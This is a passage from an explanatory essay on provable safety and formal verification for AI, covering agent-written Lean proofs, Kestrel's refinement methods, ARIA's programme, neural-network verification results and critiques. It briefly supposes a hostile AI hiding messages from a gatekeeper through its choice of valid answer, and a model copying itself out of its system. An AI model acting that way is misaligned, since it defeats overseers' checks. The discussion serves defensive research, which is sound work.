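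Anthropic's earliest attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The September team solved this with a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on. Language models turned out to be good at splitting proofs into lemmas in this way, as Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped in 2023.

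In the November run, each agent worked without internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. Lean could verify the finished proof, but it couldn't control what else the agents might do while writing it.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work revealed 34 notable departures from the published record. The most substantial was in the argument for one important theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

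### Why software is different

The length of these proofs is strong evidence against an old worry about provable safety, that the proofs would be too much work to write. It is weaker evidence about specifications, because mathematicians had agreed on what both theorems say long before Axiom started. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can compare that line with its Lean version without reading any of the 13 million lines that follow. The classification theorem takes longer to state because it includes 26 exceptional groups.

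Most software has no such agreed statement. A specification for a messaging app would have to cover accounts, lost phones, group chats and much else, and would change with every new feature. Software proofs also differ from proofs in mathematics, where a hard theorem may need a new idea but usually rests on widely used definitions. The steps in a software proof are often elementary, but they involve definitions that exist only in that program. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, specifications that used a project's own supporting definitions failed about 15 percentage points more often than others in the same project.

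Some researchers working on what they call secure program synthesis want AI to produce software, a specification of what would make it secure, and a proof that the software meets the specification. All three have to be developed together because a security property refers to the operations of a particular program. The specification also has to cover enough security properties. The firm Symbolic Software reported serious vulnerabilities in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, that lay outside the properties its developers had proved. Tegmark said in 2025 that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal, which will be a much harder test of these methods than short functions are.

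### Machine learning at Kestrel

Kestrel has also used machine learning to reduce the work. Its own list of research includes only one such project, DerivationMiner, which aimed to extract stepwise refinement derivations from existing code. A collection of derivations would be useful because programmers normally publish only the finished program, without the design decisions that led to it. Kestrel researcher Eric McCarthy built a tool for finding similar code and the software that processed the project's 23 terabytes of material.

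McCarthy later worked on a project that trained an early transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to advise ACL2 users on how to fix failed proofs. More recently he has been improving a server that connects AI models to ACL2 through MCP, a common standard for giving models access to tools. A model can use the server to propose a proof, read ACL2's response and try again. McCarthy gives no success rates for either tool, so it is hard to tell how much labour they save.

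He does this work partly for AI safety. He wants the software that runs AI models verified as soon as possible, so that nobody can steal or misuse a model and no model can copy itself out of the system it runs on. Kestrel's methods suit this goal well because the software around a neural network is ordinary code. The proofs would cover that code but not the network's own behaviour.

### Whole programs or refinement steps

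In most vericoding tests, the model writes a program freely and then has to prove it correct. It could instead choose refinement steps, each of which comes with most of its proof. In a 2024 talk, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Shaowei Lin argued that this correct-by-construction approach is preferable to having a model generate code token by token, one short piece of text after another. The talk presented a roadmap by Atlas and Topos, which describes formal verification as the best protection against attacks on the systems society depends on, and AI as the way to make it widespread. Lin later helped to write the vericoding benchmark.

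The factorial loop that APT can produce shows the difference. To compute 4!, it starts with n = 4 and a running product a = 1, and then goes through these values:

| n | a | a × n! |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 0 | 24 | 24 |

The last column never changes, and this invariant proves the loop correct. A model that writes the loop directly has to discover the invariant, and the agents in *Vero* got stuck on this kind of step. A model using APT could instead choose the transformation that produces the loop. It would then have to prove only the applicability conditions, and APT would generate the rest of the proof.

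Ye and colleagues offer some indirect support for refinement. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the simpler versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. With refinement, a developer can start with the simple version and reach the efficient one through proved steps. The agents rarely worked this way. They settled on their code early and kept adding to the proof, even when changing the code would have helped.

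Refinement's weakness is that someone must first build the library of steps. A model writing freely can use algorithms that no existing transformation produces, and its training data probably contains far more finished programs than derivations. None of these benchmarks compares the two approaches directly. The best method may combine them, with the model writing small pieces freely and using refinement to connect them.

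### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, describes its £59 million programme in *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched the programme to develop the approach that became guaranteed safe AI. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrations in physical settings such as energy grids.

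In late 2025, ARIA shifted its efforts from the specialised AI systems to the tools, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they could use the tools themselves. It later cancelled a planned second round of demonstrations in physical settings and made cybersecurity the main application, but let existing projects finish. An updated plan followed in May 2026. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, is its director.

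ARIA dropped the second round because it concluded that developers had not kept the most dangerous models off the open market. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot, which made sense if developers might hold those models back. The difficulty of proof had little to do with the decision, but the programme will now produce less evidence on whether anyone can build a trustworthy world model of a physical system.

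As of late 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that everyday software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. This work is much closer to HACMS than ARIA's original plan was. Kathleen Fisher, who once led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive (*Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, Times Higher Education, September 2026), though ARIA does not connect the new direction with her background. Its researchers now have to find out how much of a real system they can prove secure, as HACMS did with a quadcopter, but with AI doing work that once took experts years.

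## Doubts that proof can cover learned systems, and the replies

The main critics of provable safety accept that AI is getting good at finding proofs, but they doubt the earlier steps of describing the world and defining what is safe. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers two of them, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann co-wrote the 2024 paper but argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, which is less than some of its supporters promise. Omohundro added a more forceful defence in a comment below the post.

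Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, and was offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but has seen many papers with exaggerated claims about it.

### A trained network has no design to refine

Training produces only a large set of numbers that work well on the training data, without the chain of justified steps that a Kestrel derivation provides, so any proof has to start from the finished network. Hatfield-Dodds considers such a proof hopeless for language models, because even a small one has a few billion parameters.

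Verifiers can prove some properties of smaller networks. A typical property is that the network still labels a photograph correctly if every colour value changes by at most a small amount. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron. These ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows the result to between −½ and ½. The best tools also track how neurons depend on each other, but they still need to split hard problems into cases, and the number of cases can double with every split.

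*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on such problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Average time limit | Winner's result |
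|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 settled, 139 proved |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safe system stays safe, for every state in a bounded region | Under 2 minutes | 12 of 12 settled, 6 proved |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 settled, 8 proved |
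| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image leave its label correct | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 settled, 127 proved |

The collision-avoidance problems show progress, since some originally took days and others never finished. Both these problems and the image generators have only five inputs, which helps explain why tools can handle generators with tens of millions of parameters. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved about it involved changes to a single pixel.

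Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and they label only about 60% of their test images correctly. A language model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the guarantees still cover only some inputs. One such network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct labels if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

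These proofs also have a larger trusted base than Kestrel's. The competition accepts a tool's verdict that a property holds without requiring a proof that a separate program can check, though Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Hatfield-Dodds argues that conclusions based on exact arithmetic are irrelevant to real models. That seems too strong for properties that hold with some margin, but rounding can change the answer near a decision boundary. Under the competition's earlier rules, two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted correct.

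Ammann largely agrees that the weights of large models are intractable, and Omohundro agrees that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers. Both instead rely on a simple gatekeeper that checks outputs and blocks any answer whose proof fails. The objection therefore defeats attempts to prove properties of a large network itself, but does not apply to checking outputs.

It does affect replacement if the developer wants to recover an algorithm from a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues cite *Opening the AI Black Box* for this approach. In that 2024 paper, Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and tried to turn each network into a Python program automatically. Their tool converted the network's internal state into bits or whole numbers, then searched for formulas that updated it in the same way. It succeeded on 32 tasks,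 including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing code directly. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62.

That is a good result for tasks known to have short programs, but it is weak evidence about skills such as recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody has a short program. By 2025, Tegmark was emphasising vericoding, which does not require extracting the old algorithm. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such code but doubts that it can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the networks' risks will remain.

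This objection doesn't apply to Kestrel's usual work, because its developers start from a specification. They would face a mild version of it with old code whose programmers didn't record their reasons, though such code at least has named parts and a structure that people chose.

### Harm has no agreed formal definition

Some safety requirements are easy to write as formulas. Suppose a car must always be able to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. If its speed is v, its reaction time is r and its brakes slow it at a rate b, the distance to the obstacle must be greater than vr + v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, this distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

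There is no such formula for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Advice to double a dose of medicine may help one patient and kill another, so the specification would have to include facts about the patient and a prediction of what the patient will do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone has to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Once a capable system is optimising a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, that measure may stop tracking harm.

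One set of problems in the verification competition shows how far current proofs are from this goal. It uses small networks that sort sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, and a separate language model turns each version into a list of numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right label to every point in a box around those lists. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot's replies.

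Supporters reply that a narrow specification can still be worth proving. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole car even though they cannot define correct object recognition. Ammann adds that a specification need not describe everything people want. It can list states the system must not enter, or require only that a simple backup controller can always return it to safety. In one design, the verifier checks just two steps ahead and switches control to the backup if the advanced controller is about to take the system outside the region from which the backup can recover it.

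Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes much of what people use AI for. Replying to the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss only closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the work is feasible, then cite the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the movement as a whole, though Ammann states the limits explicitly.

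DNA synthesis shows how narrowing a specification can make a proof easier. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called for synthesis machines that would not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies that the machine only has to refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board. Comparing a sequence with a list is ordinary software, and Kestrel's methods should suit it well. The board still has to make the hard judgement of which sequences are safe, and the proof does not cover that judgement.

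Ammann's more ambitious proposal is to check whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. The test would be deliberately cautious and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits the full plan is too hard for now. Even if it worked, a test for cell entry would miss some harmful sequences, such as those that encode toxins.

Checking outputs against a specification also doesn't stop an AI from hiding messages in them. If a problem has 1,024 correct answers, a hostile AI can send a 10-bit message through its choice of answer, and any of them will pass the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution. Where that requirement is too strict, Ammann would limit how much information the AI's choice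 of answer can carry.

All three routes need a specification, so this objection applies to each of them and to Kestrel as well. In the badge-reader trial, a misread timing requirement caused most of the Specware program's critical failures. But the buyer and the developers could have settled that requirement by talking to each other, whereas a general definition of harm can't be settled that way.

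### A proof is only as good as its world model

The stopping-distance formula assumes a dry road. On a wet road where the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop. A car 40 metres from an obstacle therefore hits it, even though the proof is valid and the car satisfies the specification under the dry-road model.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft. Engineers formally verified its onboard software before it landed on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software from running. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data on starting conditions, and that this data is often impossible to collect.

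Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees needs much less data than one that predicts 43.7. For the car, the developer could assume only that the brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second squared, which might cover icy roads. The proof would then hold on almost any road, but the car would have to keep 210 metres from every obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models of complex systems that are cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful, and he calls the claim that this is feasible "risible".

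Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, does not settle the matter. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as Ammann notes, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. A robot can win matches even if its model is occasionally wrong, so winning does not establish the limit that a safety proof needs.

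The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly such errors add up when the model may be wrong with probability ε at each of n steps. The table uses ε = 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 steps, and its last column shows a weaker bound, 1 − nε.

| Steps | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0 |

A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep the bound at 99.9% for a whole day, ε would have to be about one in 86 million.

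The first bound assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread across as many different runs as possible, and only the weaker bound is guaranteed to hold. Both bounds are pessimistic in that they count every modelling error as a failure, when many would do no harm.

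They also assume that someone knows ε. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.0001, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error, under the conditions of real use. An attacker would look for different conditions, in which the model is wrong more often.

Dickson expects useful proofs to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that this may be enough if the system must pass a new check before each period. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they do not stop errors in the model from accumulating. Ten periods of 1,000 steps, each with a bound of 0.905, give an overall bound of 0.368, the same as one period of 10,000 steps. The overall bound improves only if someone corrects the model along the way or a backup takes over before an error does damage.

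The proof holds only if the model is right, so Ammann wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That overlooks the condition on the guarantee, since the monitor is there to check for signs that the model is wrong. His objection does count against anyone who presents the proof as sufficient by itself. A monitor is also little help when the first sign of an error is the accident.

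Both sides agree that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. Ammann sees an advantage in writing those assumptions into a formal model, where other people can inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving safety relative to a model only moves the problem to the model, and would rather spend the time listing specific threats and how each could be stopped. The two approaches could be combined, since a list of threats is a natural starting point for a world model.

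Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs a model accurate enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try.

This objection applies most to output checking, because the gatekeeper has to predict what an action will do. The other two routes can avoid it by proving only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, but then the proofs don't cover the consequences that people care about. Kestrel needed little more than an accurate model of C for its packet-handling code, but deriving the software for a car's brakes would also require a model of the road.

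### Attacks through the hardware

The proof for the login machine relied on each operation preserving the rule that no session opens without a password. Suppose one bit in memory records whether a session is open. An attacker might use Rowhammer to flip that bit from 0 to 1, opening the session without any operation. The proof doesn't rule out this attack because it covers only changes made by operations. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that attackers have compromised verified systems through their hardware, citing a 2019 review of Rowhammer by Onur Mutlu and Jeremie Kim.

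Omohundro replies that what the proof must cover depends on how attackers can reach the machine. If they can reach it only through its intended digital connections, a proof about the software may be enough. If they have physical access, designers need a model of the device and a proof that covers a stated class of physical attacks, which he says goes beyond common practice today. Rowhammer complicates this division because ordinary software can trigger the physical fault, so designers have to include such faults in the model even when no attacker can get near the machine.

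The 2024 paper's long-term answer is to build systems from simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, that have their own physics-based proofs. Larger systems would inherit guarantees from their parts, much as refinements combine, but each lowest-level proof would still depend on a physical model and careful manufacturing.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that the buyer must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Even if a digital signature shows that a file is unchanged, the factory may have added a hidden circuit to the hardware.

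Hatfield-Dodds, who has doubts about physical proofs, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked. He wins if no such design, with at least three working copies, exists by the end of 2026. If one does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Success would be encouraging, but a lock is much simpler than a computer, so a tamper-proof chip would still be a long way off.

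Hardware attacks threaten all three routes equally, because the gatekeeper, the replacement program and the verified network all have to run on a physical machine. They threaten Kestrel's software just as much, but people expect less of its proofs. A customer who wants a packet handler without software bugs can leave faulty memory to someone else, while a government that wants to contain a hostile AI needs the hardware to be secure as well.

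### An older objection to program proofs

In a 1979 paper, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program proofs in general. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the result in their own work, and that nobody would do this with proofs about programs because they are long and dull. This objection applies to all three routes and most directly to work like Kestrel's. Omohundro blames the paper for setting computer science back by decades.

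A better answer is that proof checkers have removed much of the need for human readers. Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company announced in October 2026, exposed errors in the published arguments. But a checker cannot verify that a specification expresses what people want, so people still need to read and argue about specifications in the way De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.
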